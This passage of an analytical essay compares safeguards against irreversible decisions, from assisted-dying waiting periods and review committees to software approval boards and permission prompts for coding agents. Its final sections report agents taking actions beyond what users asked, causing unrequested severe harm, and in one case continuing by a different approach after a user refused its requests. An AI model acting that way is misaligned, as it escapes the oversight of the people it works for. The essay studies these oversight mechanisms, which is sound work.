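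Opponents of the California change made a related argument about medical error. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund told lawmakers that many disabled people had received a mistaken terminal diagnosis and gone on to live full lives, and that "a bad day should not be a death sentence a few hours later". The California League of United Latin American Citizens argued that people without adequate medical care do not choose freely. Official figures show that 94.3% of those who died under the California law in 2025 were receiving hospice or palliative care, but people can be enrolled in care that is poor or comes too late.

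Alexandra Snyder of the Life Legal Defense Foundation, a law firm that opposes assisted dying altogether, saw the 15 days as a cooling-off period before an irreversible decision. People who support assisted dying can also accept this argument. Someone who dies after deciding too early cannot complain, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that a short wait is safe. The disability group also pointed out that California does little to monitor the law and, unlike Oregon, does not publish patients' reasons for using it.

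*Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) covers 58 people in Oregon who had asked for assisted dying or contacted an advocacy organisation. Fifteen met the study's criteria for depression. Three of the 18 who received a prescription were depressed, and all three took the medication despite the 15-day wait. Of the patients who qualified for assisted dying in Oregon in 2025, doctors referred only two for a psychological or psychiatric evaluation. Supporters of waiting periods can argue that the time matters more when so few patients see a specialist. But the three cases suggest that a wait can leave treatable depression undetected if nobody uses the time to examine the patient.

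### The case against waiting

A 15-day wait may take up most of the time left to a person with a settled wish and a few weeks to live. Chandana Banerjee, a palliative care doctor in California, told KFF Health News that many patients were afraid to raise the subject until they were very close to death. During the wait they lost the ability to decide, fell into a coma or died. Patients must also be able to take the drugs themselves, so those who can no longer swallow or stay conscious may lose the option even if they have not changed their minds.

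Amanda Villegas's husband Chris died of bladder cancer in 2019, before his 15-day waiting period ended. She said hospital staff had earlier told the couple, wrongly, that assisted dying was illegal. Such misinformation makes a fixed wait more harmful, because patients lose time before the official period begins. Susan Eggman, the state senator who wrote the change to the law, argued that the whole process took several weeks to several months and was hardest on people in rural areas and underserved communities.

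The wait also harms people who survive it, because every patient with a settled wish has to suffer for 15 more days, while only the few who would change their minds in that time benefit. In Canada's 2019 figures, about four people died before completing the process for every one who withdrew. This suggests that reversals are much rarer than deaths during the process, but the ratio is not enough to determine how long a wait should be, since some people would have died first or withdrawn under any rule.

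Supporters of the shorter wait add that other safeguards remain. Two doctors must still confirm the diagnosis, the prognosis and the patient's capacity to decide, and must refer anyone who shows signs of a mental disorder to a specialist. These checks screen for depression and coercion directly, whereas a waiting period helps only if the problem becomes apparent during the wait. Advocates also say they have seen no evidence of an involuntary death under the law. Limited monitoring makes this less reassuring, but opponents have not produced figures for such deaths.

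How to weigh these errors is a moral question. People who regard an unnecessary death as incomparably worse than a prolonged one will favour a wait even when reversals are very rare. Given the same data, those who give great weight to a dying person's suffering and control will oppose it.

### Waiting periods for buying a gun

American laws on handgun purchases provide stronger evidence that a delay can prevent deaths. Under a waiting period, a buyer can collect the gun only some days after paying for it or applying to buy it. States introduced and repealed these rules at different times, so researchers can compare changes in deaths in those states with changes in other states over the same years. They can also count the deaths the law is meant to prevent, which is impossible in assisted dying because nobody records which deaths were mistakes.

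*Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined changes in state law since 1970. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, though the suicide estimate depended more on the choice of statistical controls. The paper also examined the federal Brady Act, which from 1994 to 1998 imposed a waiting period of up to five business days on states without an adequate system of their own. Because Congress imposed this change, it is less likely to have been a response to those states' own trends in violence.

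Other studies agree on suicide more than on homicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides and no significant effect on homicide. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared 32 states that had to change their rules with the states that already complied. Gun suicides among people aged 55 or over fell by about 6%, but homicides and suicides overall did not change significantly. The Act also introduced background checks, but the fall among older people was larger in states that gained both a wait and a check than in those that gained only a check, which suggests that the wait contributed.

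A waiting period can delay only people who do not already have a gun, and most gun suicides involve a gun that was in the home beforehand. If the state's total falls by 2% to 5%, the effect on new buyers in a crisis must therefore be much larger. The same reasoning makes the 17% estimate for homicide harder to accept, because many guns used in crimes did not come from a licensed dealer in the preceding days.

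*Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) examines the nationwide surge in demand for guns in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases than in states where buyers could take a gun home at once, which suggests that some buyers lost interest when they had to wait. Homicides were also a few per cent lower in the states with delays.

In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review of existing studies, RAND rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides as moderate, its second-highest grade, and the evidence that they reduce suicides overall as limited. The effect on overall suicides matters more to the law's purpose, because the law does little for a person who survives one crisis but then dies another way. That effect is also harder to measure, because guns account for only about half of American suicides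 and a small change is easily lost in the total.

Some people remain suicidal after a waiting period ends. *Mortality among Recent Purchasers of Handguns* (Wintemute et al., 1999) found that the gun suicide rate among Californian buyers in the first week after purchase was 57 times the rate in the general population. California already had a 15-day waiting period, so the buyers who killed themselves that week had either planned further ahead or remained in crisis for more than two weeks.

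### Passing wishes and settled ones

The share of passing wishes that end during a waiting period depends heavily on how quickly they fade. Suppose half of a group's passing wishes end within a certain period, half of the rest within the next period of the same length, and so on. The table gives the share that would end during waits of the lengths used in California and Canada.

| Time for half the wishes to pass | Ended within 2 days | Ended within 15 days | Ended within 90 days |
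|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 7 days | 18% | 77% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 5% | 29% | 88% |
| Never (settled wish) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cutting a wait from 15 days to two removes the most protection from people whose low mood lasts about a week. A two-day wait still keeps people from acting on most wishes that pass within a day, and even 15 days does little about a depression that lasts for months. Someone with such a depression needs treatment during the wait, so Canada's 90 days of assessment with offers of help make more sense than a 90-day wait without either.

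A gun purchase in a crisis probably belongs near the top of the table, because the delay can outlast the crisis and inconveniences an ordinary buyer for only a few days. Most people who request assisted dying have lived with a fatal illness for some time, and two doctors have examined them, so more of them probably belong in the last row. For them, delay doesn't change the decision, and the risk of dying or losing capacity first grows as they wait. The Canadian withdrawal rates fit this account, but the large swings in Chochinov and colleagues' study suggest that it may not describe every patient.

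The same two groups exist among instructions to agents. A user who orders an agent to delete a project in anger may regret it by the next morning, and a one-day hold would prevent most such deletions. A deletion planned weeks ago, or one based on a belief nobody has questioned, will seem just as reasonable after the hold as before it.

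## Committees that approve beforehand and committees that review afterwards

A waiting period gives a passing wish time to fade, but it doesn't correct a doctor's mistaken belief that a patient qualifies. Countries that allow assisted dying use committees to catch that error, but they disagree about when the committee should act. In Spain, a commission must approve each case before the patient can receive help to die, while in the Netherlands and Belgium, committees read the doctor's report after the death. All three countries publish figures, but they don't all count the same things.

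### Spain's three decisions before the act

In Spain, the responsible doctor, the consulting doctor, and the regional commission can each refuse a request, in that order. The commission normally acts through two of its members. The patient can appeal any refusal to the commission, which has 20 days to answer, and the two members who first judged the case may not take part. If the commission rejects the appeal, the patient can go to court. If the request is approved, the doctor and patient choose the date themselves.

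*Informe sobre los cinco años de la ley de eutanasia en España* (2026), by Derecho Morir Dignamente, a group that campaigns for access to assisted dying, gives provisional figures for 2025. Of 1,187 completed procedures, 565 ended in an assisted death and 157 in a refusal. In another 374, the patient died while the request was being processed, and in 91 the request was withdrawn. The responsible doctor refused 135 requests, the consulting doctor 29 and the commission's two reviewers 13. These refusals total 177, twenty more than the 157 procedures reported as ending in refusal.

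Spain's health ministry (Ministerio de Sanidad) explains the same discrepancy for the previous year in a note to its *Informe Anual 2024 sobre la Prestación de Ayuda para Morir* (2025). The count by stage includes every refusal, even those later overturned on appeal, while the count of outcomes includes only procedures that ended in refusal. For 2025, the outcomes of appeals account for the whole difference. Of the 68 people who appealed, 18 won, one withdrew the request and one died. The match is less exact for 2024, when the two counts differed by 16 although 20 appeals succeeded.

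The ministry's final figures for 2025 are slightly higher. Europa Press' *Un total de 574 personas recibieron la prestación de ayuda para morir* (2026) reports 1,219 completed procedures, of which 574 ended in assisted death, 382 in the applicant's death during processing, 165 in refusal and 98 in withdrawal. Doctors and commissions issued 188 refusals in all, and 20 of 72 appeals succeeded.

| Who decides | Requests judged, 2024 | Refused, 2024 | Refusal rate, 2024 | Refused, 2025 (provisional) |
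|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible doctor | 776 | 96 | 12.4% | 135 |
| Consulting doctor | 609 | 40 | 6.6% | 29 |
| Commission | 529 | 21 | 4.0% | 13 |

The refusal rate falls at each stage. This would happen if each check removed some of the requests that don't qualify, but also if later reviewers deferred to earlier ones. The commission's members know that two doctors have already agreed, which primes them to agree too.

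The figures also don't show whether the commission's 21 refusals in 2024 were right. The commission may have caught ineligible requests that both doctors had missed, or it may have blocked valid ones. Derecho a Morir Dignamente has asked the authorities to publish the reasons for refusals, which would help to settle this. In 2025 the commissions overturned 20 of the 188 refusals, or 11%, on appeal. That is a minimum for wrongful refusals, because some people who never appealed may also have had a good case.

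Some patients die while waiting for prior approval. In 2024, commissions took a median of ten days to decide after the consulting doctor's report, and 45 people died during this step, about twice as many as the commissions refused. Many of the 45 would probably have died before an assisted death anyway, since patients typically waited another 15 days after approval, and 83 people died in that later period. So at most 45 people lost the option because a commission had to approve it.

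Refusal rates also vary widely under the same law. In 2024 they were 8.6% in Catalonia and 26.4% in Andalusia. They were 5.4% for people with cancer and 46.3% for people with several illnesses, though the latter group had only 41 people. Regions with higher rates may receive more doubtful requests or judge similar requests more strictly, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a commission is careful, even within Spain.

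### The Netherlands reviews deaths that doctors report

A Dutch doctor does not need anyone's permission to perform euthanasia. The law requires the doctor to consult at least one independent colleague, who sees the patient and writes an opinion, but the doctor makes the decision. *Toetsingsprocedure*, a guide by the review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie), describes the review that follows the death. The doctor reports the death to the municipal pathologist at once, with a detailed account of how the case met the legal criteria. The pathologist examines the body, checks that the papers are complete and contacts the public prosecutor, who must declare that there is no objection before the burial or cremation. The file then goes to a regional committee.

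A secretary with legal training reads the file first, marks it as straightforward or as raising questions, and drafts a finding. A lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist then judge the straightforward cases online. If any of them has doubts, the case moves to a meeting, where the committee also discusses the files that the secretary marked as raising questions. The committee can question the doctor under review in writing, and it invites that doctor to an interview before reaching an adverse finding. A favourable finding closes the case, while an adverse one goes to the prosecutors and the health inspectorate, who decide separately whether to take action.

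Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025* reports that the committees received 10,341 notifications and faulted seven cases, two of which dated from 2024. Because they were clearing a backlog, the committees judged over 900 more cases in 2025 than they received. They therefore faulted seven of about 11,250 cases judged, or 0.06%. The rate was also 0.06% in 2024, when they received 9,958 notifications and faulted six cases, according to Ministerie van VWS's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2025).

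Five of the seven adverse findings concerned how the doctor carried out the act. In another case, the doctor who was going to perform it had sat in on the consultant's conversation with the patient. In the last, the patient had a psychiatric illness and the doctor had not consulted an independent psychiatrist. A commission that approves cases beforehand could have caught at most the last two, because the other five mistakes would not yet have happened when it gave approval.

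The secretaries marked 95.3% of the notifications as straightforward, and committee members moved only 65 of these, fewer than 1%, to a meeting. The secretaries may be sorting very accurately. But members receive each file with a draft finding, which primes them to agree, and inattentive reading would also produce little disagreement. The committees could test how accurate the sorting is by sending members a random sample of files without the draft.

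### What the Dutch committees find fault with

*Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide not meeting due care criteria in the Netherlands* (David Miller and Scott Kim, 2017) examined the 33 cases that the Dutch euthanasia review committees had faulted from 2012 to 2016. The committees had published 32 of them. In 22 of those, the doctor had broken only procedural rules, either on consulting a colleague or on carrying out the act. In the other ten, the doctor had failed a substantive criterion, most often the rule that the patient must have no reasonable alternative.

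Even in those ten cases, the committees focused on how the doctor reached the decision. They criticised doctors for being overconfident or unprofessional, and seldom addressed whether the patient should have had an assisted death. Specialist consultants tended to agree with the doctors whom the committees later faulted, so the independent opinion often repeated the first doctor's mistake. Miller and Kim concluded that the Dutch system checks whether doctors work thoroughly and professionally, and that it is unclear how far this enforces strict limits. Since they studied only cases with adverse findings, they could not estimate how many breaches the committees missed.

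The law partly explains this emphasis. The committees decide directly whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted an independent colleague and carried out the act with due medical care. The other three criteria require the doctor to have been convinced that the request was voluntary and well considered, that the suffering was unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that no reasonable alternative existed. For these, the committees ask whether a doctor could reasonably have reached that conviction. A doctor who investigated carefully but reached the wrong conclusion can therefore still meet these criteria.

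Seeing thousands of cases helps the committees correct recurring mistakes. They noticed that some doctors did not start again from the beginning when the act did not go as planned, and from July 2025 they applied a fixed rule to such cases. A matching passage was added to the professional guideline for doctors and pharmacists later that year.

### Belgium and the doctor who sat on the commission

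Belgian doctors also report euthanasia after the patient's death. All reports go to a single body, the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia. Half of its sixteen members are doctors, and the rest are lawyers and people from organisations concerned with incurably ill patients. In 2025 the commission reviewed 4,486 reports and sent none to the public prosecutor.

The Belgian commission needs a two-thirds majority to refer a case to prosecutors, so six of its sixteen members can block a referral. In the Netherlands, every adverse finding goes to prosecutors. The Belgian commission referred no cases in 2025. At the Dutch rate it would have referred about three, with a 6% chance of referring none, so that one year is only weak evidence of leniency. The longer record is stronger evidence, because the commission did not refer a case until October 2015, thirteen years after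 the law took effect.

The composition of the commission led to a case before the European Court of Human Rights. The doctor who ended Godelieva De Troyer's life at her request in April 2012 was also co-chair of the commission that reviewed her death. De Troyer had suffered from depression for about forty years. Her son, Tom Mortier, learned of her death the next day.

At the time, doctors submitted reports in two parts, one anonymous and one sealed and containing the names. The commission read the anonymous part first and opened the sealed part only if a majority of members had doubts. Members who recognised a case as their own could decide whether to withdraw. The Belgian government told the court that the doctor had followed the commission's practice of staying silent during the discussion.

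In *Mortier v. Belgium* (October 2022), the court found unanimously that Belgium had breached its duty under the right to life to investigate deaths properly. The commission had not been independent, because its procedure let a doctor vote on his own conduct, and relying on him to stay silent was not enough. A later criminal investigation had also taken too long. The court did not reject retrospective review itself. By five votes to two, it found no violation in Belgium's rules on what must happen before euthanasia, or in how the doctors had applied them to De Troyer.

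The case shows that removing names, which protects privacy and keeps members from favouring a colleague they know, can also prevent the other members from noticing a conflict of interest. A clerk who knows the names and does not vote could exclude the doctor concerned before the members see the file. Spain's commissions also normally leave out names when they review a case after the death, so they need a similar arrangement.

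### Deaths and details missing from the reports

A committee that reviews euthanasia deaths afterwards depends on doctors to report each one and describe it fully. In *Reporting of euthanasia in medical practice in Flanders, Belgium*, Tinne Smets and colleagues (2010) used an anonymous survey of doctors who had signed death certificates in 2007 to estimate that only 53% of euthanasia cases in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, had been reported. Doctors were less likely to report the cases that most needed review, those in which they had not consulted a colleague. They had consulted one in 98% of the reported cases but in only 55% of the unreported ones.

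Few of these doctors seem to have knowingly hidden a reportable act. Those who considered their act euthanasia reported it 93% of the time. Most of the others classed it as something else, such as relief of symptoms. Requiring prior approval would not catch these cases either, since a doctor who does not consider an act euthanasia will not apply for permission to perform it.

Similar Dutch research estimated that doctors reported 81% of cases in 2015. If they reported the same share in 2025, they would have left about 2,400 deaths unreported, compared with the seven cases the committees faulted.

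Reports that do arrive can leave out a decisive detail. In an interview for the Dutch annual report, Marie-José Burger, an ethicist on one of the committees, said that consultants do not always record whether they spoke with the patient alone. She explained that even eye contact with a relative or the patient's own doctor can stop a patient from speaking freely or reversing an earlier choice. Without a note of who was in the room, the committee cannot judge how far to trust the patient's answers. The committees have asked the organisation that trains the consultants to remind them to record this.

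*Euthanasia in Belgium* (Raus et al., 2021) criticises the country's monitoring because Belgium's euthanasia commission relies mainly on the doctor's own account, so it has little chance of detecting a breach that the doctor does not mention. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of its actions has the same problem. A log kept by a separate program records actions that the agent leaves out.

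### Why the Spanish and Dutch rates are not comparable

Spain refused 13.5% of its completed procedures in 2025, while the Dutch committees faulted 0.06% of the assisted deaths they reviewed. These rates are not directly comparable, because the Spanish figure includes refusals by the two doctors. Dutch doctors also refuse requests, but those requests never reach a committee. The Dutch committees publish no figure for these refusals, though they suggest that they may outnumber the assisted deaths.

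A fairer comparison uses only the Spanish commissions, which review a case after two doctors have approved it. They refused 4.0% of such cases in 2024, which is still more than 60 times the Dutch fault rate. The difference has several possible reasons.

The Dutch committees may find few faults partly because doctors have already declined the cases in which they would have found one. A Dutch doctor who goes ahead with a doubtful case risks an investigation, and so has reason to turn the patient down. A Spanish doctor can send the same case to the commission and let it decide, because the doctor faces no penalty if the commission refuses. Sah's theory predicts that people will approve more readily when their approval only leads to another check.

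The penalty may also affect how committees decide. A patient can appeal if a Spanish commission refuses a request. But a Dutch committee that faults a doctor sends a colleague's file to the prosecutors, so its members may want much stronger evidence before they do that. Prosecutions are very rare, and the first doctor tried under the 2002 law was acquitted in 2019.

The tests also differ. A Spanish commission checks that the legal conditions are met, while a Dutch committee considers, on the hardest questions, whether the doctor's conviction was reasonable. The Dutch rate excludes unreported deaths. All these differences could produce a large gap between the two rates even if the committees were equally good at spotting a wrong case.

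The official counts therefore do not show which system lets fewer wrong cases through. Researchers could learn more by giving the same anonymous files, some with planted breaches, to members of both kinds of committee. This would measure how often each kind misses breaches visible in the files, though it could not measure deterrence or detect anything the doctor left out.

### Victoria's permit

In the Australian state of Victoria, officials must approve each assisted death beforehand. Once two doctors have assessed the patient and the patient has made a final request, the coordinating doctor applies to the head of the state health department for a permit. The department has three business days to decide, and nobody may supply the drug without the permit. A separate board reviews cases afterwards, so Victoria, like Spain, uses both prior approval and later review. In the law's first year,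 to June 2020, doctors assessed 348 people, the department issued 231 permits, and 124 people died under the law.

People disagree about what the permit adds. The government presented it as one of 68 safeguards in what it called the most conservative law of its kind in the world. Under the law, however, the department checks whether the doctors have completed the request and assessment process properly, and its staff do this by reading the forms, without seeing the patient.

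*Prospective oversight and approval of assisted dying cases in Victoria, Australia* (White et al., 2021) reports interviews with 32 doctors who took part in the system during its first year. The doctors generally accepted the need for oversight, but many found the approval process bureaucratic and worried about delays for patients who were close to death. Their accounts support the view that the department mainly checks paperwork, but the department was checking these doctors' own work, and doctors rarely have a chance to notice a mistake that a permit system prevents.

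Checking paperwork can catch some substantive errors but not others. A specialist's opinion missing from the file makes the form incomplete, but it may also mean that the doctors failed to establish how long the patient is likely to live. However, a reviewer cannot tell from a completed form whether the doctor assessed the patient's decision-making capacity carefully or ticked the box after a hurried conversation. A permission system for agents that checks only for a ticket number and a named approver has the same limitation.

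Western Australia and Queensland later passed similar laws that require no permit and rely on review afterwards. If Victoria's permit prevents many substantive errors, review boards in those two states should find more ineligible patients among the people who died than Victoria's does. The comparison would have to allow for differences in eligibility rules and in how hard each board looks for breaches.

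### Change-approval boards in software

Software companies face a similar choice many times a day. Some require a change-approval board, a group from outside the development team, to approve each change before it reaches the live system. Others let a colleague review the change and rely on monitoring to find problems afterwards.

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now owned by Google, has surveyed software teams since 2014. *Accelerate*, by DORA's founders Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), uses the survey results to compare teams that needed outside approval for every change, teams that needed it only for high-risk changes such as those to a database, teams that relied on review by colleagues, and teams with no approval process.

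Approval by an outside body correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. It did not correlate with the change failure rate, the share of changes that harm the service and need repair. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that such approval was worse than no approval process at all. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with this kind of formal approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers, and again found no evidence of fewer failures.

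Forsgren and colleagues doubt that people outside a team can judge a complex change well from a description of it. Waiting for approval also leads teams to bundle their changes. If each change has a 2% chance of breaking something and a team releases twenty together after each weekly board meeting, about 33% of releases will break something, and the team will then have to search twenty changes for the cause. An agent that proposes hundreds of changes a day would make the bundles far larger.

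These surveys show only correlations. A company may set up a board because its systems often fail, which would hide any benefit the board brings. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and DORA reported these in broad bands, the lowest being 0% to 15%, so a drop from 10% to 5% could have gone unnoticed.

For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, analysed firms' own records of almost a million changes to their live systems in 2019. Approval boards had passed more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms the board had rejected no changes all year. The regulator questioned how effective such boards were. It also found that firms with smaller and more frequent releases had a higher share of successful changes, which is consistent with DORA's account of bundling.

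A board with a high approval rate may still be useful. Spain's commissions approved 96% of the cases they judged in 2024, and a board that sees only carefully prepared changes should approve most of them. Developers may also prepare more carefully when they know they will have to answer questions. But if boards prevented many failures this way, teams with boards should have reported fewer failures, and DORA found no sign that they did.

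The software evidence applies mainly to changes that a team can reverse. DORA's failure rate includes every faulty release that a team withdrew within minutes. Quick repair is a good substitute for prior approval of such releases, but not of a change that deletes the only copy of a database. In the survey, teams that required outside approval only for high-risk changes performed neither better nor worse than others.

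The survey could not have detected the main benefit of such a rule. Suppose a team makes 5,000 changes a year and has to repair 5% of them. If a board prevents one unrecoverable deletion, the failure rate falls from 5.00% to 4.98%, even though that deletion might have done more damage than the other 249 failures combined.

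## How people use agent permission systems

Britain's financial regulator questioned approval boards that passed more than 90% of major changes, and users of coding agents approve at least as readily. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

A perfect reviewer who read every permission prompt would also approve nearly all of them, because nearly all the proposed actions are harmless. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten are wrong, a perfect reviewer refuses ten. A user who approves 97% refuses 300, which could include all ten wrong actions or none. The approval rate therefore can't be used to work out what share of wrong actions users approve or what share of harmless ones they refuse.

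Automatic reviewers refuse actions about as rarely as people do, even though boredom doesn't affect them. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the actions it checks, according to Trębacz and colleagues. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that a similar reviewer at Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, blocks about 4%.

| Who decides | On what | Share refused |
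|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Permission prompts | 3% |
| Claude Code users | Plans | 39% |
| Codex's automatic reviewer | Actions outside the sandbox | about 1% |
| Cursor's automatic reviewer | Actions that simpler rules have not settled | about 4% |

The second row is the best sign in the usage data that people pay little attention to permission prompts. Claude Code can present a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic concludes that users examine plans more closely than commands.

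That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Users may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or takes a roundabout route, even if it isn't dangerous. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined logs that developers had agreed to publish from almost 18,000 coding sessions. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of its turns. The 39% rejection rate for plans may simply reflect how often people are dissatisfied with an agent's work. Users who have corrected a plan also have less reason to refuse the steps that follow from it.

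The rise from 93% to 97% is even harder to interpret. Refusals more than halved in five months, which could mean that users grew more careless or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of commands that triggered a prompt was also changing, because more users were writing rules to allow some commands in advance. Anthropic doesn't separate these causes. Measuring users' attention requires knowing which actions were wrong, as in the experiment with paid testers.

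### Rules that remove the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because it can run almost any code. In its announcement, Anthropic does not specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if the shares are of all active users, but only about half did if they are of users with rules.

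62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. According to Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" lasts beyond the session for shell commands but not for file edits.

Other companies have found the same habits. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with all checks off. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, and found that developers were giving Claude Code extensive rights to download web content and to read, write and delete files without asking. People who publish their settings may be less careful than average,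 but Anthropic's figures cover its users more broadly and show the same pattern.

Experienced users are more willing to let agents act without permission prompts. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of these users had presumably learned which tasks the agent handles well, while others may have been tired of responding to prompts. The data cannot be used to separate the two groups.

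Broad rules might be less common if people could write narrower ones in plain language. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and the third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

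The group with rules did worst, with about 60% of the overreaching actions going ahead, compared with about 40% under step-by-step approval and 46% with the automatic reviewer. Most of the rules were cautious, with 114 of the 140 requiring the agent to ask first. But people then approved the agent's requests, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead had explicit approval. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

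Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't explain why people with rules approved more. It does show that "ask" only postpones a decision. A "never" rule for deleting shared data protects against a careless click later, but it also blocks deletions that someone wants.

### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many probably do different things at different times.

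About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% look more closely at unexpected requests. 69.2% were less willing to approve a request if it involved deletion, and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion. More than half would never give an agent administrator rights over the whole machine. One interviewee asks the agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good enough, prefers to do the deletion personally.

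If people behave this way, the overall approval rate understates how carefully they treat the few requests that matter. But these are self-reports, and people tend to overrate their own diligence. Anthropic's paid testers, who had less to lose, missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so it is hard to believe that nearly half of users read every request carefully. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted becoming less careful over time.

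Interviewees gave time pressure and the number of requests as reasons. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," said one. Usage data from GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, make this plausible. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed 13 million sessions from June 2026, which contained 761 million calls to a language model, or about 59 per session, and nearly as many tool uses. If 0.8% of those tool uses were irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own customers, a system that requested permission only for irreversible actions would interrupt users about once every two sessions. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different products.

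Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people approve out of habit or haste. Some tools treat approvals this way when they learn from past answers what to allow in future. Bindschaedler and colleagues' study of past decisions also supports this advice.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one command and refusing any action that would have the same effect. This would also make it harder for an agent to get a wrong action approved by rewording it.

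### Interrupting instead of approving

People who switch off permission prompts can still watch the agent and stop it. Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Since experienced users also approve more actions automatically, Anthropic reads this as a change from checking each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The study acknowledges that harder tasks could explain part of the rise.

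Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. In their logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. Their sample consists of open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, so neither study establishes what is typical. Cursor measures chats rather than turns, and about 7% of chats under its automatic reviewer include at least one interruption of the user.

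Interruptions are a poor defence against irreversible actions because they usually come too late. A command can delete a directory in less than a second, before anyone watching has read it. People also interrupt mostly for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Preventing damage was not among the common reasons Anthropic listed.

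In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect an agent as it works, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Checking the result at the end works well for code, which the user can still reject, but it can't bring back a deleted file that had no copy.

### Sessions flagged for review

If people read permission prompts carelessly, having an automatic reviewer decide instead should reduce harm in ordinary use. Anthropic made one comparison using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity, and irreversible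 harm to a whole company scored 10.

Harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic reviewer. The gap appeared at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatically reviewed ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged or how many there were in total, so the automatic reviewer's advantage could also be larger than these shares suggest.

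Users also chose their own mode, so people who opted in to the automatic reviewer may have been doing different work from those who approved actions manually. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally does their most dangerous work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse even if they read every prompt carefully.

A manual session may also include many commands that ran without a prompt because the user's own rules allowed them. The automatic reviewer ignores the broadest of these rules. Some of the gap may therefore come from ignoring those rules rather than from better judgement about individual actions. That would still be a good reason to use the reviewer, but it wouldn't show that people are bad at answering prompts.

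Using a model as the grader may also favour the automatic reviewer, which is itself a model. If both tend to infer more permission than the user gave, the grader will count harm that the reviewer allowed as harm the user requested. Severity is also hard for a model to judge. When another research team compared a model's ratings of damage by coding agents with human experts' ratings, the two agreed only 64% of the time.

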